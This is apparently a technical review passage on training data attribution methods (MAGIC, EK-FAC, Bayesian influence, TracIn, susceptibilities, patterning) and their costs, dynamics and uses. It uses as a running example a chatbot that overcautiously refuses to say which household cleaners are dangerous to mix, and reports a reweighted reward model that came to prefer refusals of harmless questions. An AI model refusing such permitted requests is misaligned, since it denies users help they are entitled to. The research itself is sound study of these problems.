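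MAGIC is accurate only if the investigator can repeat the training run exactly, which rules out most models that companies release as finished weights. The result of training must also change smoothly with the examples' factors, and with many ordinary training recipes it doesn't. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred ordinary training steps before the run are often enough to make it smooth, but the scores then omit the effect of the data in those steps.

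### Time and memory

Kreer and colleagues give formulas that show why the two methods need different amounts of computing resources. Suppose the model has $d$ weights, and the investigator scores $n$ training examples against $q$ queries. The sampler draws $N$ copies of the model, and EK-FAC fits its curvature approximation on $N_{\text{fit}}$ examples. Layer $l$ has $a_l$ inputs and $b_l$ outputs.

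| | Local Bayesian influence | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | $N_{\text{fit}}\,d + \sum_l (a_l^3 + b_l^3)$ |
| Scoring | $N(n+q)\,d$ | $n\,q\,d$ |
| Extra memory | $N(n+q)$ | $\sum_l (a_l^2 + b_l^2)$ |

These growth rates leave out constant factors. For Bayesian influence, the number of training examples is multiplied by the number of draws $N$, because each draw is a copy of the model that has to process every example. EK-FAC needs the gradient of each training example only once. The product $nq$ in its growth rate for scoring comes from the inner products between gradients, and for texts of a hundred tokens or more, an inner product takes far less computation than a gradient.

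On CIFAR-10, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian influence function. The Bayesian method needs 23 million forward passes (single runs of the network on one input) to evaluate all 47,500 training images and 10,000 queries at each of 400 posterior draws. EK-FAC's preparation took little time because the network is small.

The result was reversed for large language models. Kreer and colleagues timed both methods on Pythia models of several sizes with four A100 GPUs, scoring 400 training sequences against 18 queries. For the largest models, the Bayesian influence function was about a hundred times faster and used about the same amount of GPU memory.

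The amount of computation each method used helps explain that figure. The sampler drew 2,000 copies of the model, and each copy processed 418 sequences, which makes 836,000 forward passes. Drawing the copies also required gradients for 64,000 sequences. A gradient takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about 1.03 million passes. Kreer and colleagues fitted EK-FAC on a million texts, which is equivalent to at least three million passes, or six million if the program goes through the texts once for the directions and again for the corrected values.

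By this count, EK-FAC did three to six times as much work, far less than a hundred times. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the software ran. EK-FAC ran out of memory until Kreer and colleagues turned on the software's most extreme memory-saving option, which lowers the numerical precision and moves part of the calculation to the slower CPU. Inverting the layers' matrices also took time. More memory, or a fit on 100,000 texts instead of a million, would shrink the gap considerably, although the smaller fit might make the scores less accurate.

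The benchmark also favours Bayesian influence by scoring so few training examples. With a million training sequences and the same 18 queries, 2,000 draws would require two billion forward passes. EK-FAC would need a gradient for each sequence as well as the fit, which together equal six to nine million forward passes, so Bayesian influence would take 200 to 300 times as much computation.

Bayesian influence and EK-FAC need the same number of passes through the model at about 1,400 training sequences, or 2,900 if the EK-FAC fit goes through its texts twice. If EK-FAC takes a hundred times as long as the 400-sequence sampling run, as it did in the benchmark, the two methods take equal time at roughly 50,000 sequences. By either estimate, Bayesian influence is faster only when scoring a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

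An investigator can reuse EK-FAC's fitted matrices for later queries. For the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model, these matrices take up 41 gibibytes on disk. Kreer and colleagues list as a disadvantage that their method doesn't allow such reuse, because each new query's losses must be computed on every sampled copy of the model.

If the program stores the training examples' losses and can repeat the chain exactly, it can handle a new query by rerunning only the sampler's steps and doing 2,000 more forward passes. For a million training sequences, the stored losses would take up about eight gigabytes, or 1.2 terabytes with a separate loss for each of 150 tokens. Including queries in the original run takes even less computation, because each query adds only one sequence to the hundreds or millions that every copy of the model already processes.

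Storage is the main obstacle for methods that keep a gradient for every training example. According to Kreer and colleagues, TrackStar's index of a full pretraining corpus takes up as much as 87 terabytes.

The timings exclude the search for good sampler settings. Trying 40 combinations, as on CIFAR-10, could multiply the computation by up to 40. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that such searches can take more time than the scoring, and they found that EK-FAC works well with its default settings. Recognising good settings is a more awkward problem. On Pythia-14M, the researchers could choose settings by LDS because they had 100 retrained models. If a model is too large to retrain, its owner can only check that the sampled losses level off. This check was a good guide for the image classifier, but there is no comparable evidence for language models.

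MAGIC, which works back through the training run, takes about three to five times as much computation per query as the original training. On CIFAR-10, each query took 15 minutes on one A100, and Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower for a single query. Those methods take hardly any longer for additional queries, so they become faster overall somewhere between 20 and 100 queries. Scoring all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with MAGIC would take about 2,500 hours.

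The backward calculation also needs the model's state at every training step. The original algorithm keeps only a few states on disk and recalculates the rest, so it runs each step several times. Quirke and colleagues added a version that recalculates less but stores about √n states for a run of n steps, or roughly 100 for 10,000 steps.

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of backward calculations instead. One calculation can measure any weighted combination of queries, so they choose informative combinations and estimate the individual scores from the results. With 100 calculations for 500 queries, their method SPELL reached an LDS of 0.45 on the ResNet-9 and 0.55 on the language model when they removed 1% of the data. With 50, it reached 0.34 and 0.39. These scores are well below MAGIC's. Each backward calculation also needs an extra forward one, so a fifth as many backward calculations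 takes more than a fifth of the computation.

### Choosing a method

For the chatbot that refuses to say which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, the choice of attribution method depends mostly on what the investigator has access to. MAGIC suits someone who can repeat the fine-tuning run and wants to explain a few refusals. At Olmo 3's price of $18,400 per fine-tuning run, one query would cost roughly $55,000 to $92,000. That is expensive, but Quirke and colleagues recommend the most exact method one can afford when precision is important, such as when removing dangerous biological knowledge.

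Researchers used MAGIC to score individual training tokens for a language model with seven billion weights, whose makers had filtered biosecurity-related knowledge out of its pretraining data. They fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology, and scored each of those tokens for its effect on a biosecurity test. Removing the top-scoring 10% and retraining raised the loss on the test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. So MAGIC, like Bayesian influence, is a practical way to score individual training tokens. Bayesian influence has the particular advantage of producing a full table of scores between training tokens and query tokens, which MAGIC could produce only by treating each query token as a separate query.

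An investigator who has only the finished weights can realistically use Bayesian influence or the classical approximations. With 2,000 draws, Bayesian influence would need 172 million forward passes to score the 86,224 safety prompts in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, and 4.5 billion to score all 2.25 million prompts. EK-FAC is the better choice for both jobs. ASTRA is more accurate than EK-FAC but needs a few hundred extra iterations per query, and TrackStar suits someone who expects to run many queries on a large corpus. None of these methods is very accurate on language models, so the top-ranked examples from any of them are candidates for a retraining test.

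Bayesian influence suits a narrower job, where the model is large, there are a few hundred or a few thousand candidate texts, and the question is about particular words. An investigator could use EK-FAC to pick a thousand prompts that seem to contribute to the refusal, then sample copies of the model to see which words in those prompts affect the token where the refusal begins. The thousand prompts would take about two million forward passes. The second stage would miss any prompt that EK-FAC wrongly ranked low. The Pythia-14M result is also a reason to check the findings by retraining a smaller model.

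## How influence changes during training

Some developers publish checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) along with the finished model. With these, an investigator can ask when an example mattered as well as how much. A training example that shows a refusal might help a chatbot while it is first learning to refuse but do harm later, when it is learning which requests to refuse.

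### Scores for a half-trained model

The local Bayesian influence is defined at every checkpoint, because it only needs a set of weights to sample around, which don't have to be a minimum of the loss. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the distribution around a checkpoint its "local Bayesian model".

At an early checkpoint, the loss still has a slope, so the sampler's gradient steps continue the training. The sampled weights settle slightly downhill of the checkpoint, where the penalty for moving away balances the slope, so the influence score reflects weights slightly further along in training. Without burn-in, losses that fall together during this initial descent also add to the covariance.

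Language models are usually trained on each text only once, so an early checkpoint has not yet been trained on most of the data. Lee, Smith and colleagues account for this by setting the factor of an unseen example to 0 instead of 1 and taking the same derivative there. The derivative then measures the effect of starting to train on the example rather than the effect of giving it more emphasis.

In a small dataset, the influence of an example already in the training data can differ a lot from the influence of introducing it. In the one-weight model with the measurements 1, 2 and 6, the influence of the 6 on the loss at 5 is −2.06. When the training data contains only the 1 and the 2, the influence of introducing the 6 is −8.0. Adding the 6 in full changes the average loss by −4.21, which is between these two values. With millions of examples, one example barely changes the posterior, so the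 distinction matters much less.

### When the posterior splits

Singular learning theory predicts that a Bayesian learner can change abruptly as data accumulate. Suppose there are two kinds of solution, $U$ and $V$. $U$ is simpler, with a lower learning coefficient $\lambda$ (the measure of degeneracy used earlier to test samplers), but $V$ has a lower average loss $L$. With $n$ examples, and ignoring smaller terms, the odds between them are

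$$\log\frac{P(U)}{P(V)} \approx (\lambda_V - \lambda_U)\log n \;-\; n\,(L_U - L_V)$$

The first term favours the simple solution, but the second grows faster. If the coefficients differ by 2 and the average losses by 0.01, the posterior gives $U$ 98% of the probability at 1,000 examples, half at about 1,460, and less than 1% at 2,000. This shift is a *phase transition*, and the two kinds of solution are its *phases*.

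With two phases, the earlier formula for a posterior made up of separate groups of models, known as the law of total covariance, gives the influence of example $i$ on query $q$ as

$$-\Big[\pi_U C_U + \pi_V C_V + \pi_U\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{q,U} - \mu_{q,V})\Big]$$

Here $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$ are the probabilities of the phases, $C_U$ and $C_V$ are the covariances of the two losses within each phase, and each $\mu$ is an average loss in one phase. The last term inside the brackets is the between-phase term. Its factor $\pi_U\pi_V$ is largest when the phases are equally probable and is zero when one phase has all the probability.

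Suppose a chatbot's posterior contains a blunt solution, which refuses every request that mentions poison, and a selective one, which refuses only harmful requests. The query is a refusal to say which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and its average loss is 1 under the blunt solution and 3 under the selective one. The training example is a refusal to help with a poisoning that explains what is wrong with the request. The selective solution predicts this example better, with a loss of 1.0 compared with 1.4 under the blunt solution. Within each phase, the two losses have a small positive covariance, 0.06 in the blunt phase and 0.02 in the selective one.

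| Share of the selective solution | Within-phase covariance | Between-phase term | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.060 | 0 | −0.060 |
| 10% | 0.056 | −0.072 | +0.016 |
| 50% | 0.040 | −0.200 | +0.160 |
| 90% | 0.024 | −0.072 | +0.048 |
| 100% | 0.020 | 0 | −0.020 |

Before and after the transition, the example makes the unwanted refusal slightly more likely. During the transition, it makes the refusal much less likely, because extra weight on the example moves probability towards the selective solution. When that solution has 50% of the probability, increasing the example's weight by a tenth raises its share to 51%, which adds 0.02 to the average loss on the refusal.

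Lee and colleagues predict from this that influence can change sign during training and can peak at transitions. The peak should be highest for examples on which the phases differ most, so they suggest using peaks to find the examples that characterise a transition.

These predictions assume a posterior that covers both phases, whereas a local score may contain only one of the within-phase covariances. Its sign can still change between checkpoints, because $C_U$ and $C_V$ can differ, but a peak would need another cause.

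### Dogs and sparrows

Lee and colleagues first tested the predictions on a deep linear network small enough to analyse exactly, with two weight matrices and 50 hidden units. Hitchcock and Hoogland had used networks of the same kind to test samplers. The network learned to list the features of eight objects, including a dog, a cat, a sparrow and a pine. The objects form a hierarchy, with animals and plants at the top, then groups such as mammals and birds, then individual kinds. A deep linear network that starts from very small weights learns the broadest distinction first and the finest last.

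At first, training on the dog helps the network learn about the sparrow and hinders it from learning about the pine. Later, when the network is learning to tell mammals from birds, training on the dog also hinders it from learning about the sparrow.

The reversal follows from the gradients. Each object has its own input, so a training step on the dog affects the sparrow only through the second weight matrix. That effect is proportional to the overlap between the two objects' hidden activity, multiplied by the overlap between their remaining errors. If the only features are "animal", "mammal" and "bird", the dog's correct answer is (1, 1, 0) and the sparrow's is (1, 0, 1).

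| Stage | Dog's error | Sparrow's error | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing learned | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Animals learned | (0, ½, −½) | (0, −½, ½) | −½ |
| Everything learned | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

In the middle stage, the network predicts every animal to be half mammal and half bird. A training step on the dog raises "mammal" and lowers "bird" for everything the network represents similarly, including the sparrow, for which the change is wrong. Kreer and colleagues proposed the same kind of conflict between coarse and fine categories for lemons and oranges, but in this network the stages of learning are known.

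Lee and colleagues compared the Bayesian scores with two other measures. The first was a formula for how the network at each point in training depends on an example's weight. For the second, they retrained the network without the dog and recorded the difference in loss throughout the run. All three measures gave similar curves, with sign changes and peaks at similar times. The peaks also occurred when the network's internal representations of the categories separated.

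The agreement is partly due to selection, because the published curve uses the sampler settings that correlated best with retraining. But the correlation changed smoothly with the settings, so the match doesn't depend on one particular combination. The correlation was generally highest with a strong penalty, which pushes the score towards gradient similarity. Lee and colleagues also calculated the damped classical influence function at each checkpoint, and it showed the same pattern. The reversals are therefore real features of this network's training, but they can be detected without calculating a covariance.

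In a second retraining test, Lee and colleagues removed the dog for only 100 passes through the data and added up the difference in loss from an uninterrupted run over those passes. They repeated this from starting points throughout training. Removing the dog hurt learning about the cat most around pass 3,000 and helped it most around pass 6,000, when the network was learning to distinguish the two. The Bayesian scores were lowest and highest at about the same times. The critical period for the sparrow came earlier, as expected for a broader distinction.

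This is good causal evidence about the immediate effect of an example. It doesn't show a lasting effect, because the comparison ended when the dog returned to the data. In this network, later training would probably erase most of the difference.

### Induction and brackets in Pythia

To study language models, Lee and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used checkpoints of Pythia-14M. They grouped tokens by their role in the text, into classes such as parts of words, opening brackets and closing brackets. They then averaged the normalized influence between every pair of classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

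One class consists of *induction patterns*. If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, a model can predict "Dursley" by copying what followed "Mrs" the first time. Attention heads that learn to do this are called induction heads. The influence between tokens in induction patterns strengthened from about step 128 until about step 30,000, then declined. Earlier research on Pythia's internal circuits found a similar timetable for the induction mechanism.

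Very early in training, opening and closing brackets had a helpful influence on each other, but this influence soon became harmful as the model learned to tell them apart. In a finer analysis, the influence between opening and closing brackets of the same type later became helpful again for curly, square and angle brackets, but not for parentheses.

The public checkpoints were too far apart to show exactly when induction appeared, so Lee and colleagues trained their own Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. They tested it on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first, and no two sequences shared a token. The losses on the second halves of different sequences became strongly correlated just after the model's induction heads began to form, while the losses on the first halves showed no such change. The second halves have only the repetition in common, so this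 is much stronger evidence that the scores can detect a learned mechanism than a link between related words would be.

Lee and colleagues then tried to use the timing. They trained a model with three million weights for 15,000 steps and quadrupled the loss on induction patterns during a different 500-step window in each run.

| Start of the window | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| Step 0 or 1,000 | Delayed, or never stable |
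| Step 2,000 | Similar to normal training, but the heads stayed strong for longer |
| Step 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000 | Faster formation |

The induction heads formed at about step 7,000 without intervention, and as early as step 5,000 with the best-timed windows. The early windows came while the influence between induction tokens was still relatively positive, and the later ones came while it was falling quickly.

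All the runs had the same starting weights and data order, so the differences between them come from the intervention. But the influence score was generally falling over this period, so any other quantity that changed steadily with training time would have predicted the same ordering of windows. A stronger test would use the scores to choose a window for a behaviour whose timing was not already known. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next.

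### Adding up influence along the path

Other methods also use checkpoints, but combine them into one score for each example. The simplest is TracIn, from *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020). If each training step uses one example, the change in the query's loss at that step is attributed to that example. An example's score is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that used it, and the scores of all examples add up to the total fall during training.

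Recording every step is impractical, so TracIn approximates the changes with gradients at $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\sum_{c=1}^{k} \eta_c\,\nabla\ell_q(w_c)^\top \nabla\ell_i(w_c)$$

Here $\eta_c$ is the learning rate around checkpoint $c$, and a positive score means that the example helps. The formula adds up gradient similarity over the run. It can also score a text that was never in the training data. Pruthi and colleagues interpret that score as the effect the text would have had if training had used it at each checkpoint. For one image classifier, they found different mislabelled images using different checkpoints, with more deer and frogs early in training and more trucks later.

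TracIn measures each change in loss when it happens, regardless of whether the change lasts. If an example lowers the query's loss early in training, TracIn attributes the full reduction to that example, even if later training would have produced the same reduction anyway.

SOURCE, the method of *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, estimates how much of each push on the weights survives to the end, typically using three segments of the run. In a direction of curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ has two effects:

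$$\text{push from the example} \;\propto\; \frac{1 - e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{share of earlier pushes that survives} \;=\; e^{-\eta K\sigma}$$

SOURCE multiplies each segment's push by the surviving shares of all later segments, adds up the results, and takes the inner product of the sum with the query's gradient in the finished model. The numbers below use 100 steps per segment and a learning rate of 0.1.

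| Curvature | Push in one segment | Share surviving the next segment | Push left after the next segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.005% | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 37% | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 9.5 | 90% | 8.6 |

Only the most recent data matter in directions where the loss is strongly curved, while early examples keep most of their effect where it is weakly curved. When training is treated as a single segment, the result is close to a damped influence function with damping $1/(\eta K)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $K$ is the number of training steps, so the damping decreases as training gets longer.

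SOURCE can also score the influence of a single stage of training, such as the effect of a chatbot's pretraining data on the behaviour that remains after fine-tuning. Influence functions can't separate the stages because they use only the final weights. A Bayesian score at the final checkpoint can't either. Two identical texts have the same loss on every sampled copy of the model, so they get the same score even if one appeared at the start of training and the other at the end.

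Lee and colleagues point out that opposite effects can cancel out in a sum over the whole run. Suppose the dog lowers the loss on the sparrow by 0.30 in one stage and raises it by 0.28 in the next. Its TracIn score is 0.02, the same as for an example that had little effect at any stage. The sum can still be the right measure of total effect, and an investigator can avoid this problem by examining TracIn's checkpoints or SOURCE's segments separately. More fundamentally, SOURCE estimates an example's effect on the finished model, while a Bayesian score from an early checkpoint describes the response at that point in training, which may not last.

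*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) estimates the lasting effect of removing an example from a single training step. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, trained on 1% of the Pile, influence on the final loss was briefly high at the start, stayed low for a long time, and then gradually rose. Early examples lose influence if many similar ones follow, because the model learns the same thing from the later ones. Selecting better data only at the start, for less than 4% of training, gave about half the benefit of selecting it throughout.

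Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured influence without a query, by how far an example's gradient step moves the weights towards their final values. In 18 Pythia training runs, literary texts were more useful by this measure early on, and texts on science and technology became more useful later. In the model they studied most closely, the average contribution was highest in the middle of training, where Wang and colleagues found influence to be lowest. These results don't contradict each other, because distance to the final weights and effect on the final loss are different quantities, and the most influential period depends on which one you measure.

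### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

Lee and colleagues say the main theoretical gap in their work is the link between the Bayesian theory and ordinary training. The theory describes how a distribution of models shifts as the number of examples grows, whereas gradient descent moves one set of weights through the loss landscape and can get stuck or stop early.

There is some reason to expect training by gradient descent to resemble Bayesian updating. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, notes that gradient descent can be derived as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. But *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect gradient descent to favour the most degenerate solutions, as a Bayesian posterior does. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*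 (2026) describes the connection between phase transitions in the Bayesian theory and stages of ordinary training as conjectural.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct comparison between changes in the posterior and changes during training. The network stores six features in two dimensions, and its solutions look like polygons with a corner for each stored feature. Chen and colleagues predicted from theory that the posterior would move from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples, and sampling showed the change between 600 and 700. Gradient descent passed through several of the same solutions, generally from simple ones with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss, but they never saw it go from a pentagon to a hexagon. They suggest that a barrier of high loss can separate two solutions,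 making the step very unlikely in training without affecting which solution has the higher posterior probability.

They therefore propose a weaker connection, that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart but not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training. Their calculations supported this for most of the transitions they saw and were inconclusive for two. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) reports that a Bayesian theory agrees well with trained networks for a simple copying mechanism, but only after discarding training runs that got stuck in poor solutions.

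A peak in influence also doesn't show that a posterior has split, because gradient descent can produce one by itself. In the dog and sparrow network, each distinction has a strength $s$ in the data, and the strength that the network has learned by time $t$ is

$$g(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/g_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}}$$

where $g_0$ is the small starting value and the unit of time absorbs the learning rate. Changing an example's weight changes $s$ slightly. With $s = 1$ and $g_0 = 0.001$, the rate at which $g$ responds to $s$ is 0.02 when the network has learned 1% of the distinction. It reaches 2.1 when the network has learned about two thirds and falls back to 1 at the end. A larger $s$ makes the network learn the distinction sooner, and while $g$ is climbing steeply, even a small change in timing makes a large temporary difference.

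This peak comes from a single network following a smooth path, without a second phase. Peaks can therefore help locate transitions in training even if the Bayesian explanation for them is wrong. The pentagon network would be a good case for distinguishing the two explanations. Influence over its full posterior should peak at 600 to 700 examples, but a network that gradient descent has left at a pentagon has no transition there to produce a peak.

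## Uses on network components, reward models and anomaly detection

Influence between tokens can show when a network learns a mechanism, but not where in the network it is. But the covariance identity holds for any observable, so replacing the loss on a query with another quantity makes the method useful for other purposes.

### Susceptibilities of attention heads

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, used an observable that belongs to a single attention head. Let $C$ be the head, $u$ all the weights outside it, and $L$ the average loss over the training distribution. The observable is

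$$\phi_C(w) = \delta(u - u^*)\,\big[L(w) - L(w^*)\big]$$

The delta function keeps the other weights at their trained values $u^*$, so $\phi_C$ is the change in average loss from varying this head alone. The *susceptibility* of the head to a token $y$ in a context $x$ is

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\; \ell_{xy} - L\big)$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. Without the $L$, this would be the Bayesian influence of the token on the observable. Subtracting $L$ accounts for the fact that a larger share of the data for one token means a smaller share for all the others.

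Suppose three altered copies of a head raise the average loss by 0, 0.02 and 0.04.

| Token | Loss on the token in the three copies | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 | −0.0037 |
| B | 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | +0.0016 |
| C | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | +0.0003 |

Damage to the head makes A harder to predict and B easier, so the trained head must raise A's probability and lower B's. Baker and colleagues therefore interpret a negative susceptibility as "expression" of a token and a positive one as "suppression". The second interpretation isn't quite reliable, because zero corresponds to the average token, which the head helps to predict. A slightly positive score can therefore mean that the head has no effect on the token, as with C.

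Baker and colleagues calculated susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a two-layer transformer with three million weights, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a table of numbers. The first component accounted for more than 95% of the variance in each layer and mostly reflected where words begin and end. The second separated the five heads that earlier work had identified as the induction circuit (two induction heads and three heads whose output they use) from the other 11. The five heads tended to express induction patterns, while the others suppressed them. The same division appeared in all four networks they trained from different random seeds.

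This result depends on the relative sizes of the scores, not only their ranking, because it comes from principal component analysis. The overall scale doesn't matter, since the analysis standardises each head's scores first. The second component accounts for only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, so sampling noise could easily have hidden it. The agreement between the four networks is good evidence that the component is real.

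Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with two simpler quantities, the loss on each token and the change in that loss after switching off a head. The correlations were very small, so susceptibilities measure something different, though this doesn't make them a better guide to circuits. Gradient similarity can't replace them, because the average loss and $\phi_C$ both have zero gradient at a minimum, which makes the classical influence of every token on $\phi_C$ zero. The susceptibility comes entirely from higher-order terms, such as the one that compares how two losses curve, so the covariance can detect something here that the classical formula misses.

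In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used susceptibilities to group tokens. For each of 780,000 tokens from the Pile, they computed one susceptibility per attention head in Pythia-14M, then linked tokens with similar lists of susceptibilities. Using an algorithm that looks for clusters with many links inside and few to the outside, they found 510 that they could interpret, including words that start a sentence, exponents in formulas, and opening brackets in multiple-choice questions. Asterisks for multiplication and for emphasis fell into separate clusters, although the token is the same.

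The clusters depend on which tokens have similar patterns of scores, so an error that scaled all of one head's scores equally would not affect them. To check the clusters, Gordon and colleagues compared them with the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are commonly used to split a network's internal activity into interpretable parts. Half of the clusters matched a feature. The autoencoders came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, so it is hard to say whether the other half are discoveries, errors, or the result of differences between the two models.

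### Choosing data to produce a wanted change

Susceptibilities predict how a change in the data affects the network. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) proposed working backwards from a wanted change in the network to the change in the data that would produce it.

Let $\chi$ be a matrix of susceptibilities with one row per observable and one column per training example. Apart from a constant factor, a small change $dh$ in the examples' weights changes the posterior averages of the observables by $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. There are usually far more examples than observables, so many different changes in the data would produce the same $d\mu$. The pseudoinverse $\chi^\dagger$ picks the smallest one. If no row of $\chi$ is a combination of the others, it is

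$$dh = \chi^\dagger d\mu = \chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}d\mu$$

Suppose there are two observables and three examples, and someone wants to raise the first observable by 1 and lower the second by 1:

$$\chi = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad d\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad dh = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The solution gives the first example more weight and the second less. It does not change the weight of the third, because that example moves both observables in the same direction.

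Bayesian influence avoids inverting a Hessian, but patterning still requires inverting a matrix, though a much smaller one. If two observables respond to the data in nearly the same way, changing them by different amounts depends on small differences between their rows, and the inverse magnifies any sampling error in those differences. So in principle, patterning needs more accurate covariances than ranking does.

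Wang and Murfet tested the idea on small transformers that classify strings of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested. Their training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are incorrectly nested. Two rules therefore fit the data perfectly, one that checks the nesting and one that only compares the counts. The omitted strings show which rule a network has learned, because only the nesting rule rejects them.

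The two solutions have equal loss, so the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore used the two learning coefficients as observables. Under simplifying assumptions, the formula favours the nesting rule by weighting each string in proportion to the difference between its two susceptibilities. They looked for strings with large differences and found two recognisable types. "Almost nested" strings would be correct without two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two parentheses too many of one kind, and their closing parentheses tend to come too early.

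They generated more strings of each type, added them to the training data and trained 100 networks on each version.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

The almost nested strings eliminated the nesting rule in all 100 networks. This was predicted but not obvious, since near-misses might equally have taught the networks to check nesting more carefully. The almost equal strings also shifted the networks in the predicted direction, but they did so by lowering both rules' learning coefficients, the nesting rule's by more, rather than by raising the counting rule's as predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a first-order prediction.

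Wang and Murfet used the susceptibilities to find two types of string, then chose how many to add without solving for exact weights, so the experiment supports the ranking more than the covariances. They report no comparison with strings chosen by a simpler score.

### Debiasing reward models

A *reward model* is a network that scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use its scores to train the chatbot. It learns from pairs of answers in which people or other models have marked one as better. The answer marked as better is often longer, so reward models tend to overvalue length, and many also favour headings and bullet points. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used patterning to reduce these biases in a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google.

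They measured the bias with RM-Bench, a test that presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the Easy part, the wrong answer does in the Hard part, and the styles match in the Normal part. The ordinary reward model chose the right answer in 87.6% of Easy comparisons but only 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

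The observables were the average losses on the three parts. Wang and colleagues sampled 400 copies of the reward model, calculated the susceptibility of each observable to each of 74,508 training pairs, and gave pair $j$ the weight

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^\dagger d\mu)_j$$

The target $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$ specifies a higher loss on Easy and lower losses on Normal and Hard, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. About 5% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the worse answer counted as the better one, and used the absolute value of the weight. They then retrained the reward model on the reweighted pairs. A second version used 15 observables, one for each part of the test in each of five subject areas.

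| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 observables | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 observables | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

These are averages over five training runs. With three observables, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so style affected the scores much less. The reward model didn't become more accurate overall, because it lost as much on Easy as it gained on Hard. The 15-observable version improved overall accuracy slightly but lost more than that on RewardBench 2, a separate test. Neither test is fully independent, since the method uses losses on RM-Bench, and Wang and colleagues consulted both tests when they chose the targets.

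The worst side effect was on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. With three observables, accuracy on the Easy comparisons in this category fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Training a chatbot with this reward model could well encourage it to refuse the question about household cleaners.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to 2,112 training pairs in which a long, helpful answer beats a short refusal. The method had reduced these pairs' average weight to 0.27 and swapped the labels of 27% of them, which taught the reward model to prefer the refusal. The pairs' length explained about 60% of the reduction. When Wang and colleagues reset the pairs' weights to 1 and retrained the model, accuracy fell by 13 points instead of 44, and the gain on Hard remained. This retraining test shows that a small group of examples caused most of the damage. The 15-observable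 version avoided the problem without this correction.

Wang and colleagues quote results for SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a reward model while it is scoring answers. SteerRM's best published gain on Hard was 13.2 points, compared with 14.2 for patterning, but the two gains were measured on different reward models. SteerRM also needs no retraining, whereas calculating the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors. Reusing the weights without calculating new susceptibilities raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B.

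Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler score, the difference in length between the two answers. Reweighting by length alone raised accuracy on Hard to 72.0%, but cut it to 46.3% on Easy and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. The comparison is weak because they matched the size of the weights to those from patterning and didn't tune it. Gentler reweighting might have done much better.

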